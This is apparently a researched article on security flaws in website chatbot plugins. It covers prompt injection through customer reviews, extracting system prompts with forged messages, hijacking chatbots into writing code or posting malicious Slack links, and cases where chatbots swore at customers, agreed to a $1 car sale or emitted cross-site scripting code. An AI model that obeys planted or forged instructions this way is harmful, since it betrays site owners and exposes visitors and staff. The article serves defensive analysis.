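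### Keeping strangers' text out

Crawlers remove the separation between a site's own text and user-generated content (UGC), and Kaya and colleagues built a tool called UGCBuster to restore it. The tool groups the text on a page by its position in the page's code, then uses a language model to look for signs of user posts, such as usernames, dates and question threads. It identifies the containers that hold these posts and gives each a confidence score. The owner or developer can then exclude the containers from the index or review their contents.

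The researchers tried it on three pages from each of ten online shops. It found the right containers and wrongly flagged only one other, at an average cost of about $0.05 a page.

That result is promising, but the test was very small. Pages on one site usually share a layout, so the 30 pages amount to little more than ten separate trials. A tool that failed on a quarter of all sites would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding on all ten. The researchers also didn't report rerunning the hostile-comment experiment with UGCBuster in place.

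An attacker might fool UGCBuster as well, because it relies on a language model that reads the text it is supposed to isolate. The attacker could write a review that resembles a product description, or include an instruction aimed at the tool. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper noted that its defences had not been shown to withstand attackers who adapt to them.

Most shops should be able to afford these checks, which would cost about $1.75 for 35 pages and $100 for 2,000. Repeating them at every crawl would add up, but a plugin could probably check one page of each layout and reuse the result until the design changes.

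Many WordPress plugins could separate the owner's text from comments without guesswork. WordPress stores comments separately from pages and posts, so a plugin that runs on the site's own server can read the owner's text directly from the database instead of scraping the finished page. A hosted chat service that can access only the public page needs something like UGCBuster more.

Other defences clean or restrict the text instead of excluding it. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested three together on pages resembling social media posts: removing hidden text, converting deceptive characters to ordinary ones, and requiring the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence. The combination cut the attack success rate from 24.9% to 4.7%, with little loss of speed. The models already had an instruction not to obey anything in the retrieved text when the 24.9% rate was measured.

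However, about half of the remaining failures came from visible instructions, the only kind a reviewer can normally post. Removing hidden text does not stop these. The citation rule worked best against them, but Guo and Wei tested only models with downloadable weights, not the commercial models that most chatbot plugins use.

A review can also mislead a chatbot without containing an instruction. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested a consumer shopping assistant with sentences that a seller might put in a listing. One claim about stock swayed the assistant in seven of 12 trials when it appeared on a web page. When a user pasted the most effective sentence into the chat instead, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. A filter that looks for commands would find none in such a sentence. Putting the text in the tool role doesn't solve this either, because the model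 is supposed to use retrieved text as information.

Excluding reviews protects against both planted instructions and false claims, but it also stops the chatbot from answering questions shoppers may reasonably ask, such as whether other customers think a bottle leaks. A shop that wants its chatbot to answer such questions has to let the model read reviews, and should then label them as customers' opinions, place them in the tool role and check them before publication.

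Kaya and colleagues reported the risk of indirect injection to the developers of the two most widely used plugins, which were on about 11,000 sites in April 2025. Neither had done anything about it by the time the paper appeared.

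## What do system prompts control, and what do they give away?

A site owner cannot choose which message role a plugin gives to a customer's review, but can usually write the system prompt. For many owners this is the main way to control the chatbot, so they use it for several purposes. Suppose the owner of the bottle shop writes that the chatbot is named Finn, has a cheerful tone, answers questions about bottles, and may give the trade discount code only to trade customers.

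The name and the tone are safe in the system prompt, because little harm follows if the model sometimes gets them wrong. Including the discount code is a mistake, because the model reads it in every conversation, including those with people who should never see it. The rule about trade customers is also a mistake, since the model can't check who is typing and any visitor can claim to run a sports shop. If the shop's own software checked the visitor's login and supplied the code only to trade accounts, other visitors couldn't talk the model into revealing it, because the model wouldn't have it.

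Owners can also write too little in the system prompt. A general-purpose model that isn't limited to a subject may help with homework as readily as with bottles. An owner who keeps the vendor's default prompt gets rules written for every kind of business, which can't cover anything specific to their own.

### What 219 live prompts contained

Most of the 219 system prompts that Kaya and colleagues obtained by falsifying conversations with live chatbots came largely from vendor templates. By the researchers' measure, 76% contained more than four-fifths of a known template, usually one from the vendor's dashboard or documentation, and 31% were exact copies. This measure can overstate copying, because a prompt that keeps a whole template and adds a page of the shop's own rules still counts as a near copy. But the researchers also found that owners had changed little of substance. Owners had named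 the chatbot, added an address or a description of the business, told the chatbot to ask for contact details, or set a tone, such as concise or sassy. None of these common changes put sensitive, non-public information into the prompt.

The most common template, used in 36% of prompts, describes a support agent that answers from the information supplied and otherwise says it isn't sure. Kaya and colleagues based their "insecure" test prompt on it. Another 33% of prompts matched a longer template that lists constraints, including a ban on tasks unrelated to the chatbot's role. This template became the "hardened" prompt. In a third template, which made up 27%, the chatbot plays a document that the visitor can talk to. A fourth made up the remaining 4%. These shares add up to 100%, so the researchers presumably assigned each prompt to the template it most resembled.

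About 97% of the prompts included an instruction to decline questions outside the model's scope (roughly 96% in an appendix to the paper). That seems hard to reconcile with the 36% that matched the insecure type. The support-agent template has a rule to refuse questions that the supplied information doesn't cover, but it has no rule about tasks, and a request to write something isn't obviously a question. The 97% is better evidence of the vendor's caution than of the owners', because all the vendor's templates had a refusal rule and most owners copied a template.

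Around 5% of the prompts, or about 11 chatbots, instructed the model to collect names or contact details. The visitor's answer then goes to the vendor and the model provider as well as the shop, which could breach European or Californian privacy law. Kaya and colleagues think owners would struggle to foresee this, even if they follow the rules on their own systems.

The collection leaves out the 81 chatbots that did not reveal their prompts. Their owners may have written stricter prompts, although in the laboratory stricter prompts did not prevent extraction through false system messages. The collection also covers only one vendor, which had rarely updated its templates before the researchers contacted it in October 2024. By December the vendor had replaced them with stricter templates that prohibit programming, probably because customers had reported abuse. New customers get the new templates,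 but owners who copied an old one into their settings may still be using it.

### Making a shop's chatbot write code

Kaya and colleagues tested the effect of stricter system prompt wording on their imitation bottle shop. They tried to get the chatbot to write a short computer program, an attack they call task hijacking. The chatbot has no need to write programs, but language models are very good at it. The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs.

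| Models | Role of the hostile message | Insecure prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened prompt that also prohibits programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5) | system | 9.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI (5) | assistant | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| OpenAI (5) | user | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic (3) | assistant | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (3) | user | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google (3) | assistant | 9.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Google (3) | user | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
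| All 11 | assistant | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| All 11 | user | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Stricter system prompts made false assistant messages less likely to succeed. Across all 11 models, the success rate fell from 59% to 38% with the hardened prompt, and to 15% when the prompt also prohibited programming.

If a plugin protects the conversation history, visitors can only type messages, so the results for user messages matter most. Under the insecure prompt, user messages succeeded in 11 of 110 runs. That is 10%, although the paper's text gives a rate of about 20%. Ten of the 11 successes came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and one from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the two stricter prompts, no user message succeeded on any model.

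Individual models behaved less predictably than the averages suggest. With a false assistant message, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the program once in ten runs under the hardened prompt and eight times under the prompt that banned programming. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote it every time under the hardened prompt and never under the ban. With a false system message, GPT-4.1 mini broke the ban in all ten runs. A site owner can't be sure what tightening a prompt will do without testing it on the model the site uses.

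The researchers also wrote the specific ban knowing which task they would test, an advantage few site owners would have. An owner has to guess what visitors will want, and a visitor who can't get a program might settle for an essay or a translation. The general rule against unrelated tasks is a fairer test of what wording can do, and under that rule false assistant messages still worked nearly four times in ten. The zeros for user messages are encouraging, but the researchers tried only a handful of wordings and ran the full experiment with the best of them, while a persistent visitor could try fifty.

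### The car dealer and the parcel company

Chatbots had publicly strayed from their intended tasks well before these tests. In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, found that its chatbot would discuss much more than cars. The Autopian, a car website, described screenshots in which the chatbot helped write code to solve the equations of fluid flow and appeared to recommend a Ford truck. One visitor got it to accept $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe and call the offer legally binding. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* dates the incident to 18 December.

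The chatbot came from Fullpath, a startup that supplied hundreds of dealerships. According to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, the offer was not binding, and Fullpath's chief executive said that most people who tried to lead the chatbot astray had failed. There were more than 3,000 attempts over one weekend. The evidence for the successes is screenshots. When The Autopian tried the chatbot about a day after the first reports, Fullpath had largely locked it down. The dealer then dropped the chatbot. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes a later failed attempt to repeat the trick.

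A rule about scope might have kept the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot from answering requests about fluid equations, but such a rule probably wouldn't have stopped the chatbot from agreeing to sell a car for one dollar, because selling cars is within its scope. Preventing that required a limit on the chatbot's authority. The prompt should forbid the chatbot to agree to prices, but it is safer to have staff or a checkout page complete every sale at the price in the dealer's own records, so that nothing the chatbot promises changes what the customer pays.

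The parcel company DPD had a similar embarrassment in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, could not get its chatbot to connect him to a person and asked it for a joke instead, according to Fortune (2024). The chatbot went on to call itself useless and DPD the worst delivery firm in the world, swear at Beauchamp, and write a poem about how bad the company was. HRD's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* reported that DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. DPD also said that it had used AI in the chat successfully for years. One guess is that the update may have brought in a different model or removed some of the chatbot's instructions.

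Both companies were embarrassed, but there is no report that either lost goods, money or customer data. The unwanted answers cost little to generate, since a few thousand short chats with a language model are cheap. Misuse that nobody publicizes could cost an owner more, because it may continue for longer. People who trick a chatbot for fun post the screenshots, so the company finds out within a day or two, but someone who uses a shop's chatbot for free programming has good reason to keep quiet about it.

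### Prompts sent to every visitor

A visitor usually has to trick a model into revealing its system prompt, but four of the 17 plugins in the study sent the owner's prompt to the visitor's browser in plain text. By April 2025 these four plugins were on about 1,200 websites. Roughly half of those sites used a plugin whose developer fixed the leak promptly after hearing from Kaya and colleagues. The researchers report no fix for the other three plugins.

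In their earlier poster, Landerer and colleagues found system prompts in the requests that visitors' browsers sent. The plugins had apparently given the browser the prompt so that it could send it back with each message, much as other plugins did with the conversation history. A server that already stores the prompt in its settings doesn't need to do this, because it can add the prompt when it calls the model.

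The poster also describes three plugins that exposed documents site owners had uploaded for the chatbot to use. More than 250 university websites used these plugins, and some of the documents contained email addresses and possibly other non-public information. Kaya and colleagues also found live chatbots that revealed email addresses and past customer service conversations. The plugins had no built-in way to filter out such details, so owners, most of whom aren't experts, had to do it themselves. These leaks are probably more serious than the exposed prompts, because they affect people who never chose to use the chatbot.

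### Is a system prompt a secret?

Some people treat a system prompt as confidential property. Landerer and colleagues call prompts intellectual property. Kaya and colleagues point out that some owners pay specialists to write them and that reading a prompt helps an attacker plan. *Module 7*, a training page from the security vendor F5, compares a leaked prompt to leaked source code.

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025 for allegedly using prompt injection to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. The complaint called the prompt a "proprietary and extremely valuable asset". Pathway replied that questioning a chatbot through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reported that lawyers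 and academics found the trade secrets claim the most interesting part of the case.

No court has decided the question in these cases. OpenEvidence dropped the suit that October, after Doximity, a larger competitor, had bought Pathway (*OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, Bloomberg Law, 2025), and soon settled a similar one against Veracity Health. In its remaining suit, against Doximity, it gave up the trade secrets claim and relied on computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. A judge let both companies' claims proceed in January 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026). The two companies settled in October (何, 2026; Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

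The operator of a typical website chatbot would have a much weaker trade secret claim than OpenEvidence. Trade secret law generally protects only information that isn't widely known and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A system prompt copied unchanged from a vendor's documentation would fail that test.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of common security flaws many developers follow, advises against treating the system prompt as a secret or using it as a security control (*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*). Attackers can work out most of a chatbot's rules by using it and watching what it refuses, so hiding the exact wording protects little. A model also can't be relied on to follow its instructions every time. OWASP therefore recommends that ordinary software, which applies rules consistently and can be audited, decide who may do what. Passwords and keys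 should be stored in systems that the model can't read.

One of OWASP's own examples fits this principle poorly. In it, a bank's chatbot has the daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its system prompt, and OWASP warns that attackers who learn the limit could get around it. But a customer could learn the limit by trying to send $5,001. Knowing the limit helps an attacker only if the prompt alone enforces it, and then the bank has a serious problem whether or not the prompt leaks.

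The two views lead to different ratings for the same leak. If a prompt is confidential property, every leak is a breach, and a plugin that sends prompts to the browser has a serious flaw whatever the prompts contain. If OWASP is right, the severity of a leak depends on what the prompt contains. The bottle shop would lose nothing if visitors learned that Finn is supposed to be cheerful. A leaked discount code would cost it the discounts that strangers claimed before the owner changed the code, and a leaked API key would be as dangerous as one stolen from the server. The rule that only trade customers may have the code gave no real protection even while the rule was hidden.

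The 219 collected prompts mostly support OWASP's view. Kaya and colleagues write that many prompts contain operational details or private data, but they found no sensitive information in the usual changes to the templates. A leak also probably gives attackers little help when the prompt copies a template, since they can read the template in the vendor's documentation. It could help them more against the minority of owners who write their own rules, because someone who knows the exact wording can look for gaps in it. D'Angelo similarly played down the leak of Eurostar's prompt because knowing it gave an outsider no new power.

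Even so, a plugin that sends prompts to visitors has a flaw that its developer should fix. Owners type the prompt into a private settings page, and nothing warns them that visitors might read it. Most will have typed nothing sensitive, but the developer can't know which owners have included a password or a supplier's private phone number.

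## What happens when a chatbot plugin can change the site?

The Chevrolet dealer's chatbot could generate text agreeing to sell a Tahoe for $1, but it couldn't complete the sale. Most website chatbots were also limited to producing text when Kaya and colleagues began their study in mid-2024, but less than a year later, many plugins had given them tools.

### From answering to acting

By April 2025, six of the 17 plugins supported tools. Those six were on about 13,000 of the 17,474 sites, but a site's owner had to turn the tools on. The most popular hosted service introduced tools in February 2025, and about two months later the researchers found 144 chatbots with active tools, on roughly 2% of the sites that used the service.

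Of these chatbots, 43 could search the web, 40 could offer appointments through the calendar service Calendly, and 10 could post notifications in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Forty-two had custom tools, which the sites' developers defined.

The custom tools are probably the most dangerous and the least understood. Kaya and colleagues didn't test them, because triggering an unknown tool might have changed something on a real website. But the hosted service revealed some information about active tools to every visitor, which suggested that the custom ones could look up orders, query databases, write emails and help people recover passwords. Misusing a password recovery tool might give a stranger access to someone else's account, whereas misusing a search tool makes the owner pay for a search.

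The service also sent each tool's raw output to the visitor's browser. If the bottle shop's order tool returned a customer's full record and the chatbot mentioned only the delivery date, the visitor could still have read the rest.

Some WordPress plugins allow much more. AI Engine can connect a chatbot to WordPress functions, the shop software WooCommerce or any custom service, according to its page in the WordPress plugin directory. It also lets AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT manage the website from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. A guide from AI Engine lists more than 30 MCP tools, which can write posts, upload images and edit the site's design. Several other plugins offer similar access, and WordPress itself now has an MCP Adapter.

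MCP access is for the people who run the site, and it doesn't go through the visitors' chat window. An outsider who obtains it can call the tools directly, without tricking a language model. The worst publicly recorded flaws in these plugins let outsiders get this access.

### A secret token in a public index

In 2025, AI Engine protected its MCP tools with a bearer token, a secret string that gives access to whoever presents it. An AI assistant normally sends the token separately from the web address it contacts. AI Engine's optional "No-Auth URL" setting put the token inside the address, so that a site owner could connect an assistant by pasting in one line.

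WordPress publishes an index of the addresses where a site accepts requests from other software. Plugins can leave an address out of this index, but AI Engine didn't do so for the No-Auth URL. On sites with the setting on, anyone could therefore read the address and the token it contained. A stranger could then use the token to access the MCP tools and create an administrator account. An administrator can install malicious software, redirect visitors to another site or fill the pages with spam.

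Emiliano Versini reported the flaw on 4 October 2025, one day after it first appeared in the plugin, and earned a bounty of $2,145, according to Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025). Wordfence confirmed the flaw on 14 October and sent the details to the developer, Jordy Meow, the same day. Wordfence's paying customers got a firewall rule on 15 October, and Meow released the corrected version, 3.1.4, on 19 October. Wordfence made the flaw public on 4 November but didn't give its free users the firewall rule until 14 November, which left those who hadn't updated the plugin without that protection for ten days after the disclosure.

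The flaw, CVE-2025-11749, has a CVSS score of 9.8, the highest possible under CVSS 3.1 when the damage stays within the vulnerable software. The formula used earlier for the leaked API keys adds 3.89 to 5.87, the value for high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and rounds the sum up to 9.8.

Version 3.1.4 removes the address from the index but doesn't change the token. Anyone who had already copied the token could still use it after the update, so Wordfence also told owners to replace it.

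### How many sites were exposed?

The "100,000 WordPress sites" in Wordfence's headline is the number of plugin installations. A site was exposed only if it ran a vulnerable version and had enabled the No-Auth URL setting, which is off by default. There is no public count of the sites that enabled it.

Many installations probably never had the flaw. Wordfence's database record, *AI Engine <= 3.1.3* (2025), lists every version up to 3.1.3 as affected. But if the flaw was a day old when Versini reported it, a site that hadn't updated for months would not have had it, though it might have had an older flaw instead.

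Among people who did use MCP, though, the No-Auth URL setting may have been common. Switching it on is the first of two steps in AI Engine's guide to connecting Claude. The guide is undated, so it may have been worded differently in October 2025, and it warns that MCP access is for advanced users only. Still, an owner who followed such instructions would have had no reason to think the setting was unusual. About 2% of the hosted service's sites had active tools. If the same share of AI Engine's installations had the setting on, 2,000 sites would have been open to a complete takeover. The two products have different users, so this figure is only an illustration.

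Attackers have tried to use the flaw. According to its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-11749* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 5 November 2025, the day after publication. CrowdSec, a security company that pools reports of attacks from its users' servers, first saw attempts in late November and has reported 22 attacking internet addresses. The UAE Cyber Security Council also reported attempts, and Wordfence recorded two blocked attacks within 24 hours in October 2026.

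CrowdSec's commentary describes the attacks as both "highly selective" and "widespread", but 22 addresses are weak evidence for either. All four sources track attempts, which fail on any site where the setting is off, and none names a site that attackers took over. Some takeovers may have happened without anyone connecting them to AI Engine, since an intruder using an administrator account can look like a legitimate administrator.

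### A valid token, but whose?

In May 2025, Wordfence reported an earlier serious flaw in AI Engine's MCP tools to Meow. Before running a tool, the plugin checked only that the person was logged in. Many shops let customers open accounts, and WordPress can give these the lowest role, "subscriber", which normally allows little more than editing one's own profile. According to Wordfence, a subscriber could use the MCP tools to become an administrator. Setting a bearer token did not prevent this, because a mistake in the token check still let logged-in users through. Version 2.8.4 restricted the tools to administrators.

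The same mistake recurred a year later. Version 3.4.9 introduced a new way to sign in, according to the security company ZeroPath. It used OAuth, a standard in which a user logs in and approves a program's access, and the program then receives its own token. Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) explains that AI Engine accepted any valid token without checking whether the token's user was an administrator. This again let a subscriber take over the site, until version 3.5.0 fixed the flaw.

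Other plugins that offer MCP access made similar mistakes in 2026:

- **Royal MCP** didn't check permissions in most of its tools once a user had signed in. Subscribers could read private content and change or delete other people's work, according to WPScan's *Royal MCP < 1.4.26* (2026). OpenCVE (2026), a website that tracks CVE records, lists another access control flaw in earlier versions that required no login.
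- **AIWU**, the chatbot plugin that stored copies of its owners' OpenAI keys, didn't tie its tokens to particular users. It treated anyone with a valid token as an administrator, and outsiders could get one, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-9810* (2026).
- **MountDev AI MCP Connector** let outsiders register a program of their own and obtain a token with an administrator's powers. No administrator had to approve it, according to Wordfence (2026).

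| Plugin | Flaw | Affected versions | Who could exploit it | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Engine | June 2025 advisory | 2.8.0 to 2.8.3 | any logged-in user | 8.8 |
| AI Engine | CVE-2025-11749 | up to 3.1.3 | anyone | 9.8 |
| AI Engine | CVE-2026-8719 | 3.4.9 | any logged-in user | 8.8 |
| Royal MCP | CVE-2026-40775 | up to 1.4.2 | anyone | 7.3 |
| Royal MCP | CVE-2026-10750 | before 1.4.26 | any logged-in user | 8.1 |
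| AIWU | CVE-2026-9810 | before 1.5.4 | anyone | 9.8 |
| MountDev | CVE-2026-15015 | up to 1.6.1 | anyone | 9.8 |

The scores for CVE-2026-10750 and CVE-2026-9810 come from OffSeq's *CVE-2026-10750* (2026) and Rapid7 (2026). OffSeq knew of no exploitation of CVE-2026-10750 by mid-November 2026, and OffSeq (2026) had recorded no attacks on CVE-2026-9810 by the end of that month.

Nearly all these plugins confused authentication, which establishes who someone is or at least that a token is genuine, with authorization, which establishes what that person may do. WordPress already keeps a role for every user and lets plugins check whether a given user may delete a post or create an account, but these plugins either skipped that check or checked too little. The No-Auth URL flaw is the exception, because there the plugin exposed the secret.

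Developers of MCP plugins can easily forget a permission check. WordPress's own administration pages check permissions for each action, but an MCP plugin opens a second route to the same actions, and its developer has to repeat the checks there. If the plugin relies on a single check for all its tools, leaving that check out exposes every tool.

Checking only that someone is an administrator may not be enough either. WordPress can run a network of sites in which each site has its own administrator and a network administrator controls them all. In AI Engine, the administrator of one site could use the MCP tools to take over any account on the network, according to WPScan's *AI Engine 2.8.0* (2026). The plugin didn't check whether the administrator was allowed to manage the target account. This flaw affected versions 2.8.0 to 3.6.0, so the June 2025 repair didn't fix it.

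Another AI Engine flaw, disclosed in August 2026, let anonymous visitors use an AI feature meant only for the site's staff and run queries at the owner's expense. The feature accepted a token that the plugin also gave to those visitors, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75798* (2026). A flaw in the MCP sign-in code let an attacker create administrator accounts by getting a real administrator to click a link, according to INCIBE.

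Between 15 and 29 October 2026, Wordfence listed six new vulnerabilities in AI Engine, all involving missing authorization. Five had low or medium severity scores, from 2.7 to 4.3. The sixth, scored 7.5, could let an attacker take over an administrator's account through the MCP sign-in. The plugin's developer has now repaired missing permission checks in MCP access several times, which suggests that fixing them one at a time isn't working well.

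### Unsafe defaults and unsafe options

The number of sites a flaw puts at risk depends partly on whether the unsafe setting is the default or one the owner has to switch on. CVSS doesn't capture this difference, because it scores a flaw as if the necessary setting were already on.

The No-Auth URL was an unsafe option. An AI Engine flaw that let people read files on the server also depended mostly on an optional setting. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16955* (2026), subscribers could exploit the flaw only if the owner had switched on a public interface that is normally off, although administrators could exploit it without that setting.

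The June 2025 flaw is harder to classify, but it makes more sense to call it an unsafe default inside an optional feature. MCP access was off by default, as Wordfence stressed, but an owner who switched it on got an unsafe rule about who could use it. That owner had decided to let an AI assistant manage the site, but not to let every customer do so. The flaw in version 3.4.9 belongs in the same category.

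Royal MCP and the MountDev plugin exist to provide MCP access, and their records list no special setting. Anyone who installed them for that purpose was probably exposed, which makes these unsafe defaults in practice. AIWU's record lists none either, but AIWU has many other functions, so some users may never have turned on MCP.

Developers are clearly responsible for unsafe defaults. When an unsafe setting is optional, they can reply that the owner chose the risk, but this is fair only if the owner could have understood it. An owner could guess from the name "No-Auth URL" that the address needs no further login, but not that the website will publish it. "Off by default" is also a weak defence when the plugin's instructions begin by telling people to turn the setting on.

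AI Engine has since moved away from this design. According to its description in the plugin directory, desktop assistants can connect by signing in to WordPress and approving the connection, with "no shared token to manage". This avoids putting a permanent secret in a web address, but the new sign-in has had the flaws described above.

### Making a chatbot misuse its tools

An attacker can also reach a tool through the model, and vulnerability databases have begun to record such flaws. In late September 2026 Wordfence listed one in AI Engine whose title describes an indirect prompt injection against the plugin's AI "Advisor", delivered by an outsider's text through the site's error log. None of the 85 entries counted earlier mentioned prompt injection.

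Kaya and colleagues tested direct attacks on tools with their imitation bottle shop. They gave the chatbot the hosted service's Slack tool and, with minor edits, its default instructions. The chatbot was supposed to notify one Slack channel whenever a visitor mentioned the brand or a purchase. The attacker tried to make it post a link of their choosing in a different channel, read by the whole company. Employees might well click a link that seems to come from their shop's software.

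The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs.

| Models | Role of the hostile message | Insecure prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened prompt that also prohibits programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5) | system | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| OpenAI (5) | assistant | 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI (5) | user | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Anthropic (3) | assistant | 7.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Anthropic (3) | user | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
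| Google (3) | assistant | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Google (3) | user | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| All 11 | assistant | 4.8 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| All 11 | user | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Stricter system prompts, which had worked well against requests for computer programs, did not help here. With ordinary user messages, the success rate stayed at about 37% under every prompt. With false assistant messages, the success rate rose from 48% under the insecure prompt to 67% and 71% under the stricter ones.

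Three models account for almost all of the first increase: GPT-4.1 went from no successes to ten, GPT-4o from none to seven, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from two to nine. Most of the others barely changed, and two did slightly better under the stricter prompt, so the rise doesn't show that strict prompts are harmful in general. Kaya and colleagues don't explain the pattern. This is a guess, but telling a model to keep strictly to its instructions may also make it follow forged instructions more closely.

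The stricter prompts didn't help because they forbid tasks outside the chatbot's role, and sending notifications is part of that role. The attacker changes only where the notification goes and what it contains, and the system prompt has no rule about either.

The attack worked in 124 of the 330 runs with user messages. It succeeded in all 120 runs on the three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, under all three prompts, but in only two of 150 runs on OpenAI's five models. Repairing the history would therefore not have protected a site from this attack if its owner had chosen one of the four weak models.

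### Better instructions for the tool

Since the rules about the chatbot's role didn't protect the tool, Kaya and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tool's own instructions. The new version kept the tool's function but added general warnings against attempts to trigger it or change its settings, along with specific rules, such as using only the channel and topics the owner had configured. When the researchers repeated their experiments, attacks succeeded 40 to 75% less often.

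Strengthening the tool instructions takes almost no effort, and a plugin could include the stronger version for every customer. The hosted service hadn't done so when the paper appeared, although it had tightened its system prompts after the researchers' report. Its tool instructions were therefore another unsafe default, affecting every owner who switched on the tool without editing them.

Even after a 40 to 75% reduction, the 71% success rate for attacks using false assistant messages would still be between 18% and 43%. The researchers didn't publish the results for each model, so a site owner can't tell where in that range a particular chatbot would fall. They also didn't test attackers who had read the new instructions and adapted to them.

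### Why a check in code is stronger than a rule in a prompt

The model gives the Slack tool a channel and a topic. Under the hardened instructions, it is supposed to use only approved ones. The plugin could enforce the same rule in its own code by always posting to the configured channel and rejecting any topic that isn't on the owner's list. The visitor might still talk the model into requesting a post to the company-wide channel with a malicious link, but the plugin would block it, whichever model the owner had chosen.

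Ordinary software applies such a rule the same way every time, so a developer can test it once and fix any mistake with a patch. A rule in a prompt only makes the model more likely to follow it, and its effect can change when the owner switches models.

For tools that handle private data, the software also has to check whose request it is carrying out. Suppose a visitor to the bottle shop asks about order 1042. If the order tool runs with full access to the shop's database, only the model's judgement prevents the visitor from reading a stranger's order. If the tool instead takes the customer's identity from the website's login and searches only that customer's orders, the stranger's order never reaches the model, whoever the visitor claims to be.

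Some plugins limit MCP access in a similar way. MemberPress, a plugin for membership sites, gives each connected AI assistant a defined set of permissions, within a limit that the site sets. One of its connection methods is read-only, so an assistant that follows a planted instruction on that connection can't delete anything.

A person can make the final decision when the right action depends on judgement. Version 3.6.3 of AI Engine, released in July 2026, added a chat workspace for the people who run a site that asks for approval before any tool changes the site, according to AI Engine's *Changelog* (2026). This protects the site only if people read what they approve, and someone who sees 50 requests a day may stop reading them. It also doesn't suit a public chatbot that answers customers at night, when nobody is there to approve changes.

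Permission checks are less effective for a web search tool, which has to accept almost any words. Code can't easily distinguish a search requested by a customer from one planted by a competitor in a review. The plugin can restrict which websites the results come from and how many searches one visitor may trigger, but within those limits the model still chooses what to search for. The wording of the tool's instructions matters most for tools like this one, where the worst outcome is a bad recommendation. For a tool that resets passwords or creates accounts, no wording tested so far is reliable enough to replace a permission check.

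## How have chat windows and chat vendors themselves exposed websites?

A chatbot without tools can still do harm through its answers, because the chat window displays them in someone's browser. If the window handles a manipulated answer carelessly, the answer can affect the page and the person reading it. Hosted chat services add another danger because the vendor stores conversations and access rights for many websites. An intruder who gets into the vendor's systems can reach these without manipulating a chatbot.

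### When an answer becomes code

A web page contains both text for people to read and code for the browser to follow. Most chat windows turn the model's answer into page code so that visitors see bold type, lists and links. A well-designed window allows only a few kinds of formatting and shows everything else as plain characters. If a window inserts the whole answer into the page unfiltered, the browser runs any program in it, which is a form of cross-site scripting (XSS).

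Developers can easily make this mistake because the answer seems to come from their own chatbot. But visitors influence what the model writes, and so do people whose reviews it reads, so an answer is no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text that influenced it. Blocking code in visitors' messages isn't enough, since a visitor can describe the code in ordinary words and have the model write it.

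Attackers who use XSS often want session cookies. A session cookie is a string that the browser stores after someone logs in and sends to the server with each request, so that the person doesn't have to log in again. An attacker who copies the cookie may be able to use the account without a password.

Usually the code runs only in the browser of the visitor who tricked the chatbot, as it did with Eurostar's chatbot. The flaw is much more serious when someone with more access opens the same conversation.

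### What researchers showed at Lenovo

Lenovo's customer service chatbot Lena, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, had this problem. The case became public on 18 August 2025, according to OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The researchers describe it in Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025).

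The researchers used one message of about 400 characters to get Lena, Lenovo's chatbot, to put code in an answer. Lenovo's server saved the answer with the rest of the conversation. When a browser loaded that conversation, the code ran and sent the reader's session cookies to an outside server. If a visitor asked for a human, the support agent who took over would load the same conversation. The researchers said an attacker would get the agent's cookies this way too, but they didn't make clear whether a real Lenovo agent had ever opened such a chat.

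According to Cybernews, an attacker with an agent's cookie could have logged in to the support system and read other customers' chats. Code in the agent's browser could also have recorded keystrokes or shown fake messages. Cybernews reported doing none of this. It also suggested that an attacker might run commands on Lenovo's computers, install back doors and move through the network, but added, "We didn't attempt any of this." Browsers are designed to confine the code in a web page, so running commands on Lenovo's machines would probably have required a second flaw, and the researchers didn't identify one. The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, treats the harm as having already happened, but the researchers named no victim.

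Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and said it had taken "corrective actions" before any customers were at risk. It didn't describe the fix, which matters because the server had saved answers containing malicious code. Showing code as plain text in the chat window would make those answers harmless, but telling Lena not to write code would affect only new ones.

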